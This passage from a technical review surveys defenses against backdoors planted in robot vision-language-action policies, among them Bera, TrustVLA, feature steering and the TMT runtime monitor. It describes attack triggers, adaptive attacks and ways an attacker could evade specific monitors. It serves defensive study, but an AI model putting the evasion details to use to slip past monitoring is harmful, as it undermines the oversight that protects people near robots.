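$$s_j=(b_j-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b_j-\mu)$$

This is a squared distance from the mean, relative to how much normal tokens vary in that direction. Tokens whose distance exceeds a threshold are candidates. Bera also sorts the tokens into six groups by how much attention they receive and keeps the most attended group in each deep layer. Li and colleagues chose six to match the joints of the robot arm, although it isn't clear why the two numbers should be related.

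Bera masks only the tokens that pass both tests. A decoder trained to fill in missing parts of images then reconstructs the scene, and the policy acts on the reconstruction.

The experiments used real robots and two VLAs, OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA. The tasks were grasping a drink can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. The planted behaviors were dangerous movements such as hitting the table. The trigger in the main comparison was a checkerboard covering 10% of the view. The results table combines the results from all four tasks, with 30 trials each.

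| Policy | Defense | Task completed without trigger | Attacker's action with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | None | 99 of 120 | 112 of 120 |
| OpenVLA | Bera | 96 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| DexGraspVLA | None | 105 of 120 | 112 of 120 |
| DexGraspVLA | Bera | 103 of 120 | 10 of 120 |

Preventing the attacker's action doesn't always restore the right one. With Bera, DexGraspVLA completed its task in 89 of 120 triggered trials. With the best competing method, which masks random parts of the image, it completed the task in 41.

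Bera's attention test seems to have contributed less than its distance test. Li and colleagues scored variants of Bera by averaging the success rate on clean trials and the share of triggered trials in which the robot did not perform the attacker's action. DexGraspVLA scored 47.1 with no defense and 87.5 with the full defense. Replacing the attention test with a random choice of tokens lowered the score to 78.8, while replacing the distance test lowered it to 57.5.

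A checkerboard that fills a tenth of the view is also an unusually conspicuous trigger. Bera worked less well against a red bottle cap, which Li and colleagues attribute to the cap fitting the scene. Most triggers in GoBA and FlowHijack are ordinary objects too.

### TrustVLA: scoring every token and layer

TrustVLA, from July 2026, looks for a disturbance throughout the language model instead of in the last layer of the vision encoder. The user needs access to the model's activations and a small set of clean rollouts, but no triggered examples.

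A language model ends in a layer called the head, which turns a token's activation vector into a score for each of the $V$ entries in the vocabulary. TrustVLA applies the head to the activation vector $h$ of every token at every layer. It converts the scores into positive amounts of "evidence", adds them up and computes an uncertainty $U$:

$$E=\sum_{k=1}^{V}\exp(w_k\cdot h),\qquad U=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

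Here $w_k$ contains the head's weights for entry $k$. The uncertainty is close to 0.5 when there is little evidence and falls toward 0 as evidence accumulates. Fu and colleagues use it as a warning sign and don't interpret it as a probability.

In models backdoored with BadVLA or INFUSE, a trigger made the uncertainty in the late layers nearly uniform across the image. A suggested explanation is that the trigger adds the same signal to many tokens at once. Suppose two image tokens have evidence $V$ and $3V$, which gives uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.20. If a shared signal multiplies both amounts by ten, the uncertainties fall to 0.08 and 0.03, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.13 to 0.05.

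TrustVLA summarizes the uncertainties and the evidence in five statistics and combines them into one score:

$$R=\sum_{q}\eta_q\,\frac{q-c_q}{s_q}$$

For each statistic $q$, $c_q$ and $s_q$ are its typical value and spread in clean rollouts, and $\eta_q$ is $+1$ or $-1$, chosen so that a larger term always means more suspicion. Four of the statistics respond to unusually high evidence or low uncertainty. The fifth measures how much uncertainty varies among image tokens at the first layer, which rises when a trigger is present. None of them directly measures uniformity in the late layers, although the paper presents it as a main sign of a backdoor.

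The alarm threshold is a high quantile of $R$ in the clean rollouts plus a safety margin. Too few clean examples make it unreliable. In a test on stored activations, the false alarm rate on clean inputs was 17.2% when calibrating with five clean examples and 2.5% with 40. The score detected every triggered input in both cases.

### Finding and repairing the responsible region

When $R$ exceeds the threshold, TrustVLA searches for the part of the image responsible. OpenVLA divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 tokens. TrustVLA picks the eight tokens whose attention in the late layers is highest relative to their average over all layers, and uses them to propose regions of up to 16 tokens, or about 6% of the image.

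It then masks each region in turn and recalculates $R$. A region qualifies only if masking it brings the score back below the threshold. Among those that qualify, TrustVLA prefers one that lowers the score a lot while covering little of the image. If no region qualifies, the system is meant to stop safely.

After choosing a region, TrustVLA inpaints it, filling it in from its surroundings, and the policy acts on the repaired image. In clean rollouts with OpenVLA, the monitoring added 6 to 21 milliseconds to a query of roughly 110 milliseconds.

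Masking a region is an intervention, so it provides better evidence than an attention map. But it shows only that the region causes the abnormal score. The robot has to act on the repaired image to show whether the region also causes the wrong movement.

When Fu and colleagues chose the region by attention alone, without the masking search, the average success rate in triggered BadVLA rollouts recovered to 74.0%, compared with 88.4% for the full method. So attention often identifies the trigger, but it also selects the wrong region fairly often. On LIBERO-Goal, a simpler version of the search did better than the full method: taking the region with the largest drop in the score gave a success rate of 87.0%, while the full method gave 74.0%.

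### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table shows success rates with TrustVLA running, from 500 rollouts per cell. Without a defense, the robot failed every triggered rollout.

| Suite | BadVLA, no trigger | BadVLA, trigger | INFUSE, no trigger | INFUSE, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.2% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.0% | 90.6% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.8% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 93.4% |
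| LIBERO-Long | 92.8% | 84.0% | 92.4% | 86.6% |

TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered rollouts under the BadVLA attack and all 2,000 under INFUSE. It raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean rollouts for each attack. Those rollouts came from the same benchmark as the calibration data, so they are weak evidence about false alarms in an unfamiliar kitchen. A harder test added harmless white or gray patches to the image. Neither patch set off an alarm, but each was tested in only 20 rollouts, so the true false-alarm rate for each could be as high as 14%.

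JPEG compression and random noise, two simple ways of cleaning an image, failed against both attacks, and the success rate with the trigger stayed at zero in every suite. Like the noise defense that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed, they can't hide a trigger large enough to remain visible. Random noise also lowered the BadVLA policy's success rate without the trigger on LIBERO-Long from 94.0% to 85.0%.

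Most of TrustVLA's remaining failures came from masking the wrong area. When Fu and colleagues gave the inpainting step the trigger's location, average success against BadVLA rose from 90.2% to 96.1%. In a smaller check on LIBERO-Long, all the failures with the trigger present occurred in two tasks where the robot has to place objects close to other things, such as a book in a compartment of a caddy. Painting out the trigger in these tasks can damage the part of the image that the robot needs.

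TrustVLA also transferred to π0.5, though unevenly. With the trigger present, it restored success on LIBERO-Spatial to 90.8%, compared with 91.2% for the same backdoored policy without the trigger. On LIBERO-Long, it restored success to only 60.6%, compared with 79.8% without the trigger.

On the two-camera arm with the purple block as the trigger, TrustVLA restored half of the rollouts on one task and four-fifths on the other:

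| Task | Unpoisoned policy | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, trigger | Poisoned, trigger, TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put toy strawberries in a bowl | 26 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Put a block on a plate and stack another on it | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

The 15 successes are only two fewer than the 17 that the poisoned policy achieved without the trigger. In both tasks, the remaining gap is small enough to be chance. Fu and colleagues don't report how the defended policy performed on the real arm without the trigger, so we don't know how often TrustVLA would interrupt normal work there by painting out something harmless.

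Another test used an attacker who knows about TrustVLA and trains the backdoor to keep triggered images' scores close to normal. TrustVLA still flagged all 50 triggered rollouts in two versions of this attack. The test is limited, because an attacker could penalize abnormal scores more heavily or train the model to hide the shift in attention as well.

### Triggers that can't be painted out

TrustVLA can repair an image only if the trigger occupies a compact region that is separate from the objects the robot needs. A mug at the edge of the table usually meets this condition, but the triggers that An and colleagues chose often don't. If the robot has to pick up a cup and the trigger is that the cup is upside down, painting out the trigger also removes the cup. An open drawer, or any object close to a wrist camera, may cover far more than 6% of the image.

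Fu and colleagues say TrustVLA should stop the robot in such cases instead of trying to repair the image. Stopping is safer than acting on the trigger, but it would still let an attacker halt the robot by opening a drawer.

Fu and colleagues tested TrustVLA only against BadVLA and INFUSE, so their results don't show how well it would work against GoBA. *TMT* includes a real-robot demonstration of GoBA in which the instruction is to put a carrot in a pot and the trigger is an eggplant. TrustVLA could probably paint out an object like that, but only if the eggplant first raised the score above the threshold.

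### Splitting activations into features

Bera and TrustVLA measure how abnormal a policy's internal state is, without identifying what it represents. Sparse autoencoders are meant to make that state readable. An activation vector in OpenVLA has 4,096 numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one thing, because the network represents more things than the vector has numbers. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

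Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the training objective as

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i}\alpha_i(x),\qquad \hat x=b+\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,u_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\hat x$ its reconstruction, $u_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $\alpha_i$ how active that feature is. The constant vector $b$ is also learned. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes using many features.

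The features have no names after training, so a person usually looks at the moments when a feature is most active and writes down what those moments have in common. Ahmed and colleagues automated this with a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature kept its name only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time the feature was active, including in rollouts not used to choose the name.

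### Steering a robot through its features

A feature's name describes what the feature coincides with. To learn whether the feature also affects the robot's behavior, researchers steer it, which means changing its activity while the robot is running.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with individual neurons rather than a sparse autoencoder, because training an autoencoder takes a lot of data and the result depends on the dataset. They labeled each neuron by the words it makes more likely in the output. In simulation, activating neurons associated with "fast" made OpenVLA's arm move about 28% farther per step, on average, than activating neurons associated with "slow". On a real arm controlled by π0-fast, activating the "low" neurons kept the arm's path lower, but activating the "high" ones made little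 difference.

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose activity changes at key moments of the arm's movement, such as a grasp. They switched off one feature at a time and measured how often the robot still completed its LIBERO tasks.

| Part of the policy | No change | Key-moment feature off | Random feature off |
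|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, vision-language backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The effect of switching off a feature depends heavily on where it is in the network. In π0.5, switching off a single backbone feature hardly mattered, while switching off a single important feature in the action expert stopped the robot from completing any task. Switching off action-expert features that were simply very active had the same result, so the failure is weak evidence of what a particular feature means.

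Smaller changes can adjust a movement without ruining it. When Jin and colleagues amplified one randomly chosen action-expert feature, the robot lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher than usual and still completed all 30 trials.

Even a correctly named feature doesn't reliably have the effect its name suggests. In OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues held the feature for each of 14 movement concepts at a high value, and the arm moved in the named direction for 12 of them. In π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction. Holding the "+x" feature at a high value reduced the share of steps in the +x direction from 36% to 6%.

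### Has anyone found a planted trigger this way?

None of these studies found a planted trigger in a robot policy without prior knowledge of it. The robot studies all examined policies with no known backdoor and looked for arm movements, stages of a task or familiar words. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) compares features across several kinds of robot model and also didn't search for backdoors.

The closest work concerns language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to map a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to another language. The paper describes itself as the first study to map and test a backdoor with these tools. The researchers already knew the trigger, so they could compare the model's activations with and without it, which a defender who still has to find the trigger can't do.

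A defender would also have trouble getting suitable training data for the autoencoder. If none of the recorded activations come from images with the trigger, nothing in training would push the autoencoder to create a feature for it. Suppose the trigger adds $\rho b$ to an activation vector, where $b$ is a direction the autoencoder doesn't respond to. The active features then stay the same. If $b$ is also at right angles to the existing reconstruction error, the squared error grows by $\rho^2$. The defender might notice the larger error, but no feature would explain it.

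In the autoencoders that Jin and colleagues trained for layer 16 of OpenVLA, only about 3% of the 32,768 features were ever active. Those roughly 1,000 features can't span a space of 4,096 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for directions the autoencoders miss. The autoencoders captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the robot completed no tasks when the reconstructions replaced the activations. The missing 0.1% clearly included something the policy needed, and it could also include a trigger. By contrast, π0.5 still succeeded more than 95% of the time with reconstructed activations.

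A developer who holds the poisoned demonstrations is in a better position, because the trigger appears in the training data. The autoencoder might then learn a feature for it, but somebody would still have to pick it out. A trigger feature should be active in only a few recordings, but according to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and others found that most features in VLAs are like this, and that fewer than one in 200 of OpenVLA's features were general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to how that study trained its autoencoder, averaging all the tokens of an image together. If they are right, better autoencoders would have fewer narrow features, and a trigger feature would be easier to spot.

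Finding a feature for a particular object would be weak evidence of a backdoor. *FlipVLA* shows that a few activation channels in an unmodified OpenVLA-OFT are enough to tell whether a given object is in view. A clean policy can therefore have a "red mug" feature, and the backdoor lies in how that feature connects to the robot's actions. A tester could amplify each object feature and see whether the robot abandons its task, but the collapse of π0.5 after small edits suggests that this test would flag many harmless features.

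The mechanism may also share components with the rest of the network. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that language-switching triggers use many of the same attention heads that the model normally uses to produce the other language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers to identify the current language from the model's activations. After the trigger, the classifiers still classified the activations as English through the middle and late layers, although the model was about to write French. A backdoored robot policy might similarly reuse its normal machinery for picking things up, in which case a defender wouldn't find an isolated "backdoor circuit". This is a guess based on research on language models, since nobody has mapped a backdoor in a VLA in this detail.

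Features may be more useful after a robot has misbehaved. If a policy with the DropVLA backdoor let go of a bowl, a record of its named features might show "gripper opening next" while the bowl was still in the air. The record would describe the mistake but not the red dot that caused it, because Ahmed and colleagues' list of concepts covers the robot and its task, not irrelevant objects in the scene. Their automatic explanations gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 failed OpenVLA rollouts, a result they attribute to gaps in the list.

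An investigator could then mask parts of the recorded image one at a time until the "gripper opening next" feature switched off. This would combine TrustVLA's search with a feature that has a clear meaning, and it might work on backdoors that leave the overall uncertainty normal. If the search led to a feature for the trigger itself, the defender could try to suppress that feature permanently, a form of unlearning. None of these studies tested this method, and it would require a recording of the robot with the trigger in view.

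## Can a monitor catch the trigger while the robot is running?

A monitor can catch many triggered rollouts as they happen, without a description of the trigger. The best results so far come from TMT, a detector from October 2026. On unseen tasks, it caught 83.43% of rollouts triggered by GoBA's toxic box. It also raised an alarm in 8.57% of clean rollouts, so nearly all of its alarms would be false if triggers were rare. To be useful, an alarm must also come early enough, and the robot must be able to respond safely.

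### How TMT scores a query

*TMT* describes a detector that learns only from clean rollouts of the suspect policy and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The detector uses two small networks, one for the tokens that enter the policy's backbone and one for the changes between the backbone's layers.

The token branch is trained by flow matching, which π0 uses to generate actions. Training blends the tokens $X$ of a normal query with random noise $\varepsilon$ into $Z=(1-t)X+t\varepsilon$, and a network $f$ learns to predict the direction $\varepsilon-X$ from the tokens to the noise. As context, it also receives $c$, the average token vector of the previous query. At $t=0$ no noise is mixed in. Since the noise averages to zero, the best prediction for normal tokens is then $-X$. The score measures how far the network is from that answer:

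$$s_{\text{token}}=\frac{\|X+f(X,0;c)\|^2}{Nd}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The two terms nearly cancel for familiar tokens but leave a larger remainder for unfamiliar ones.

The layer branch predicts how the backbone normally transforms its tokens. If $H_l$ stands for the tokens at layer $l$, a second network learns to predict

$$\Delta_l=\frac{H_{l+1}-H_l}{\sigma_l}$$

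from $H_l$, where $\sigma_l$ is a typical size for the change at that layer. During monitoring, TMT watches one pair of adjacent layers and averages only the largest prediction errors among the tokens. A small object affects few tokens, and averaging over all of them could hide it.

TMT raises an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold, which the researchers set using clean rollouts held out from fitting. Computing the token score takes about 3 milliseconds per query.

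### Eleven detectors on unfamiliar tasks

The researchers compared TMT with ten other detectors on backdoored versions of OpenVLA-OFT. They fitted each detector on clean rollouts from three LIBERO-Long tasks and tested it on other tasks from the suite. Most of the ten come from work on image classifiers, language models or ordinary robot failures, so the researchers had to adapt them.

Only GoBA's trigger was an object in the simulated scene. BadVLA used a white patch, and DropVLA used its red dot together with the word "carefully". The table shows the share of triggered rollouts that each detector caught, with its false-rejection rate (the share of trigger-free rollouts in which it raised an alarm) in parentheses.

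| Detector | What it checks | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Input tokens and changes between layers | 100% (0.57%) | 83.43% (8.57%) | 73.6% (0%) |
| TrustVLA | Uncertainty across tokens and layers | 100% (0.57%) | 18% (50.86%) | 0.4% (0.4%) |
| ReDiffuser | Familiarity of the input | 100% (4%) | 15.14% (0.29%) | 22.8% (0%) |
| FIPER | Familiarity of the observations | 0% (1.71%) | 5.14% (1.14%) | 26% (0%) |
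| RND | Familiarity of the robot's state | 1.43% (8.57%) | 0.57% (37.43%) | 16.8% (30.4%) |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from typical activations | 0% (43.71%) | 42.86% (42.86%) | 20% (16.8%) |
| LogpZO | Likelihood of images and robot state | 0% (2.86%) | 0.29% (41.43%) | 10% (40%) |
| STRIP | Response to altered images | 22.57% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 0.8% (2%) |
| TeCo | Response to corrupted images | 0.57% (7.71%) | 5.71% (0.86%) | 6% (1.6%) |
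| DeDe | Error in reconstructing the input | 0.57% (3.43%) | 2% (6.86%) | 0% (0%) |
| DUP-MS | Activations and layer differences | 0% (0.29%) | 4.86% (0%) | 1.6% (2%) |

TrustVLA matched TMT on BadVLA, one of the two attacks Fu and colleagues used to develop TrustVLA. On GoBA, it caught 18% of triggered rollouts and raised false alarms in more than half of the clean ones. Its AUROC was 0.27, meaning it usually scored triggered rollouts as less suspicious than clean ones. Unfamiliar tasks can't be the whole reason, because TrustVLA caught only 18.6% of GoBA rollouts even when the researchers fitted it on all the tasks. A more likely reason is that GoBA's training, unlike BadVLA's, doesn't push the features of triggered images away from those of normal images.

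Some detectors could tell triggered rollouts from clean ones but had badly placed thresholds. STRIP had an AUROC of 0.94 on GoBA but caught only 4% of triggered rollouts. TMT had an AUROC of 1.000 on DropVLA, so some threshold would have caught practically every triggered rollout without a false alarm, but the threshold chosen from clean data missed 26.4% of them. A defender who has never seen the trigger has no way to find the better threshold.

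TMT's own developers made these comparisons, which they call post hoc. The ranking of the other detectors changes with the policy. FIPER caught 5.14% of GoBA rollouts on OpenVLA-OFT. On π0.5 it caught 86.67%, close to TMT's 87.67%, but with an 8% false alarm rate compared with TMT's 0%.

### A wrong goal looks like a new task

When BadVLA's patch is in view, the arm moves away from the objects it should handle, which is unusual in any task. A GoBA policy instead approaches the box, grasps it, carries it and puts it down, all movements that also occur in normal work.

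Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, built a monitor with two checks. The first detects erratic behavior by testing whether successive action chunks are consistent over the steps they share. A policy that confidently does the wrong thing passes this check, so a vision-language model also watches the video and judges whether the task is progressing. That model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues considered the delay acceptable because failures of this kind rarely need urgent intervention. That may be true of accidental failures, but an attacker can choose a goal that does harm within seconds.

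Coherent movement alone doesn't make GoBA hard to detect. TMT reports that RND caught 85.8% of GoBA rollouts, with a false-rejection rate of 3.4%, when the detectors were fitted on clean rollouts from all the tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, it caught only 0.57%, with a false-rejection rate of 37.43%. A robot picking up a box that nobody mentioned looks much like a robot doing a legitimate task that is new to the monitor.

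Deep SVDD is the most extreme example of this confusion. It flagged 42.86% of both the triggered and the clean rollouts, which is 150 out of 350 in each group if each of the seven test tasks had 50 rollouts per group. Flagging every rollout of three tasks and none of the other four would produce these numbers.

More data on normal movements would reduce the confusion but couldn't remove it. A monitor that uses only images and movements gives the same score to a robot moving the box on request and a robot moving it against instructions. To tell them apart, the monitor also needs the instruction.

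### TMT needs an earlier incident

TMT chooses which pair of adjacent layers to watch after fitting. The policy carries out more rollouts of familiar tasks, and the token branch looks for a suspicious one. If it finds one, TMT checks that rollout's prediction errors at every pair of adjacent layers. If those errors are also abnormal, TMT selects the pair where they exceed normal the most and watches that pair from then on.

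The results on unfamiliar tasks therefore describe a monitor that has already met the backdoor once, on a familiar task. The detection rates of the separate branches show how much depends on this:

| Attack | Tasks | Token branch alone | Layer branch alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoBA | Familiar | 95.4% | 88.8% | 95.4% |
| GoBA | New | 0.57% | 83.43% | 83.43% |
| DropVLA | Familiar | 100% | 72% | 100% |
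| DropVLA | New | 15.2% | 73.6% | 73.6% |

The token branch would probably detect the trigger if it first appeared during a familiar task. If it first appeared during a new task, TMT would have only the token branch, which caught 0.57% of GoBA rollouts. An attacker who knew which tasks the defender had used for fitting could avoid them.

The earlier incident also gives TMT an advantage over the other ten detectors, which learned only from clean rollouts. The experiments don't show what would happen if a false alarm led TMT to select the wrong pair of layers, or if a policy contained a second backdoor that affected different layers.

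### A simpler detector did as well on a real arm

The researchers also poisoned π0.5 with GoBA and ran it on a WidowX AI arm. When the trigger, an eggplant, was in view, the robot picked up a knife instead of the carrot. They fitted the detectors on two pick-and-place tasks and tested them on two others, with 30 rollouts per task.

TMT caught every triggered rollout without a false alarm, and so did RND, a much simpler method from 2018. RND trains one network to match the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The error is small on data like the training data and larger elsewhere, so a large error is a sign of unfamiliar input. This version of RND received only the robot's state, without camera images.

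DUP-MS, ReDiffuser and FIPER also caught every triggered rollout, but with false-rejection rates of 66.67%, 16.67% and 26.67%, respectively. TrustVLA caught none. The researchers left out STRIP and TeCo because both run the policy several times per query, which made them too slow for the robot.

RND may have succeeded because reaching for the knife took the arm somewhere it never went in normal rollouts. If so, an attacker could evade RND by choosing a target close to the usual objects. The test was also small. The published rates are consistent with 60 clean rollouts, and even with no false alarms in 60, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

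### Comparing the robot's goal with its instruction

Ordinary failure detectors often miss a robot that competently does the wrong task. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) showed this without a backdoor in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*. They gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", and it carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts. A detector based on the policy's uncertainty about its actions flagged 21% of those 95 rollouts, and one trained to predict task success flagged 7%.

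Their alternative is a simple classifier that reads the policy's activations $h_t$ and estimates which of ten known goals the robot is pursuing. If $A$ is the set of outcomes that the instruction allows, the monitor's score is

$$s_t=\max_{k\notin A}\log p(k\mid h_t)-\max_{k\in A}\log p(k\mid h_t)$$

The score is positive when the most likely forbidden goal is more likely than anything allowed.

In another experiment, Srivastava and Aqlan changed the instruction partway through a rollout. For 17 rollouts in which the robot then completed a wrong goal, the goal classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for the success detector and 0.67 for the uncertainty detector. A classifier that used only the camera image and the instruction reached 0.93, so a user without access to the activations might do nearly as well.

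The method is not ready to detect backdoors. "Move the toxic box to the right" would not be among the ten known goals, so the classifier would have to assign the robot's behavior to one of those ten. Its output can also reflect the instruction's wording rather than the robot's behavior. With the negated instructions, it flagged all 95 forbidden executions but also all 25 rollouts in which the robot completed nothing, so flagging every instruction that contained the word "not" would have done equally well.

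*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that measures, at each query, how much of the policy's attention falls on the objects named in the instruction, on the most attended other object, on the remaining objects and on the gripper. The monitor compares the sequence of measurements with one from a successful rollout, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two differ for three seconds. Across four VLAs on LIBERO-Goal, it stopped 87% to 100% of failed rollouts and 3% to 5% of successful ones.

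Nobody has tested OGAM on a backdoored policy. It might catch GoBA, since attention moves from the soup to the cookie in Zhou and colleagues' attention maps. DropVLA would probably be harder to catch, because a gripper that opens too early looks similar to most of the failures OGAM missed, where the policy attended to the right object but handled it badly.

OGAM also needs labels showing which pixels belong to which object. The simulator normally provides these, but in one test, Darwish and colleagues used an image-segmentation model with a list of nine kinds of objects. A trigger missing from such a list would count as background, so the monitor could detect it only through the loss of attention to the listed objects.

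### How many alarms would be real?

A detection rate of 83.43% sounds reassuring, but what an operator needs to know after an alarm is how likely it is that a trigger is present. If a share $r$ of rollouts contains a trigger, and the monitor has detection rate $D$ and false-rejection rate $F$, that probability is

$$P(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{rD}{rD+(1-r)F}$$

Suppose one rollout in a thousand contains a trigger. With TMT's rates for GoBA on new tasks, the result is

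$$\frac{0.001\times0.8343}{0.001\times0.8343+0.999\times0.0857}\approx 0.01$$

If 100 of 100,000 rollouts were triggered, TMT would catch 83 of them and raise about 8,560 false alarms. The table shows the same calculation for some of the other results.

| Detector | Attack and tasks | Detected | False rejections | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | GoBA, new | 83.43% | 8.57% | 1.0% |
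| TMT | GoBA, familiar | 95.4% | 0.6% | 13.7% |
| TMT | BadVLA, new | 100% | 0.57% | 14.9% |
| TrustVLA | GoBA, new | 18% | 50.86% | 0.04% |

The false-rejection rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Catching every GoBA rollout on new tasks would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.0% to 1.2%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-rejection rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one clean rollout in 1,200. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor meets that rate would take about 3,600 clean rollouts without a false alarm.

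TMT's false-rejection rate of zero for DropVLA is also inconclusive. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 250 clean rollouts, and with a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, only 6% of alarms would be real.

Calibration can limit false alarms, but only under familiar conditions. Many monitors use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful rollouts causes an alarm. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers only successful rollouts like those used for calibration. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set one failure detector to a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate on other tasks was 26.5%.

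Repeated alarms would be stronger evidence of a trigger if they were independent. Each GoBA alarm on a new task would then multiply the odds of a trigger by $0.8343/0.0857\approx 9.7$, and three in a row in the same scene would raise the probability from 0.1% to 48%. But false alarms are unlikely to be independent. A monitor that scores a certain task as abnormal may raise an alarm every time the robot performs it, as Deep SVDD seems to have done. An operator might learn more by removing unusual objects from the table before repeating the task.

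The figure of one in a thousand is an assumption. If the policy has no backdoor, every alarm is false, but if it has one, an attacker who can leave an object on the workbench can trigger every rollout of the day. The detection rates are also for existing attacks, and attacks designed with detectors in mind can lower them. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, such attacks reduced one detector's detection rate from 96–98% to 1–18%, although other detectors still caught them.

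### How late is the alarm?

The TMT monitor's average delay was zero queries for BadVLA, 0.28 for GoBA and 5.68 for DropVLA, counted from the first query with the trigger in view. These averages exclude the rollouts that TMT missed. The GoBA average means that at least 72% of the GoBA alarms came on that first query. TMT reads activations that the policy computes before the arm moves, so the robot could in principle discard the resulting actions.

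At eight steps per query, the delay of 5.68 queries is about 45 steps, or 4.5 seconds at the ten steps per second used in the OGAM experiments. With DropVLA, the gripper opens almost as soon as the trigger appears, so an alarm that comes seconds later can't stop a knife from falling.

Action chunks delay every monitor of the policy's activations, because a new object can't affect those activations until the next query. In the OGAM experiments, π0.5 was queried once per second. OGAM needs at least five seconds, because it ignores the first two and then requires three seconds of continuous deviation. Its median stopping times were 5 to 12 seconds in rollouts of up to 20 seconds.

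A monitor with a high detection rate can still raise its alarms too late to be useful. On familiar tasks, FIPER flagged every DropVLA rollout, but on average 35.64 queries, or about 285 steps, after the trigger appeared. Failed rollouts also tend to last longer than successful ones, which gives a monitor more opportunities to raise an alarm. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' data, all 262 failures ran until the time limit, so step count alone separated failures from successes perfectly. When they considered only the early part of each rollout, one monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Longer rollouts can't explain TMT's result on GoBA, where most alarms came immediately.

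### What should the robot do after an alarm?

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm set a VLA-controlled arm's motion command to zero and locked its brakes. Of 180 rollouts with deliberate faults, 83 became unsafe without the stop and 19 with it. The robot completed its task in 6.67% of these rollouts without the stop and 5.56% with it. The faults weren't backdoors, but locking the arm would also block movements triggered by a backdoor.

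If one rollout in a thousand contains a trigger, TMT's detection and false-alarm rates on GoBA would produce about 103 false alarms for every real one. Stopping the robot at every alarm would then be worthwhile only if the harm prevented by a correct stop was more than 103 times as bad as an unnecessary stop. That could easily be true of a robot holding a knife near a person, but not of one sorting screws behind a fence.

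Stopping the robot is even harder to justify for ordinary failures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the time saved by ending failed rollouts early with the time lost to unnecessary resets. Even a detector that recognized every failure immediately would lose more time than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded a limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. On their two main benchmarks, none of the real monitors they tested was clearly better than never intervening. Their calculation doesn't include injuries or damage, which are the main reasons to worry about a backdoor.

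Stopping can also be dangerous. *Physical AI* warns that cutting the power may release a load and that a legged robot may fall if it freezes in mid-stride. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a controller that estimates whether a humanoid can still stop upright and, if it can't, damps its joints as it falls. For an arm with a DropVLA backdoor, a safe stop has to keep the gripper closed, because the attacker wants it to open.

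Many systems have a series of responses for when stopping isn't enough. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes that the robot brake first, then reverse to an earlier safe position, then plan again, and finally call a human operator. It also recommends reporting how often the robot uses each response, since a robot that is safe only because it constantly stops isn't useful.

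Any response that returns control to a backdoored policy is risky, because the trigger is still on the table and the next query may start the hidden behavior again. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a scripted recovery in which the arm pauses, puts down any object it is holding, backs away and lets the policy continue. Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT rollouts, 33 included a point at which this script would have given the robot a good chance of success. Continuing without the script offered such a chance in only 14. The script helps when the policy has a bad grasp, but it doesn't remove a trigger object.

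The robot could continue if something removed the trigger from the policy's view, as TrustVLA's inpainting and Zhang and colleagues' masking do, or if a separate trusted controller took over. Otherwise a person has to decide whether it continues. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends an immediate pause and human confirmation when a real robot fails while holding something fragile. The robot also needs a safe way to wait, because the person may take longer to respond than the situation allows.

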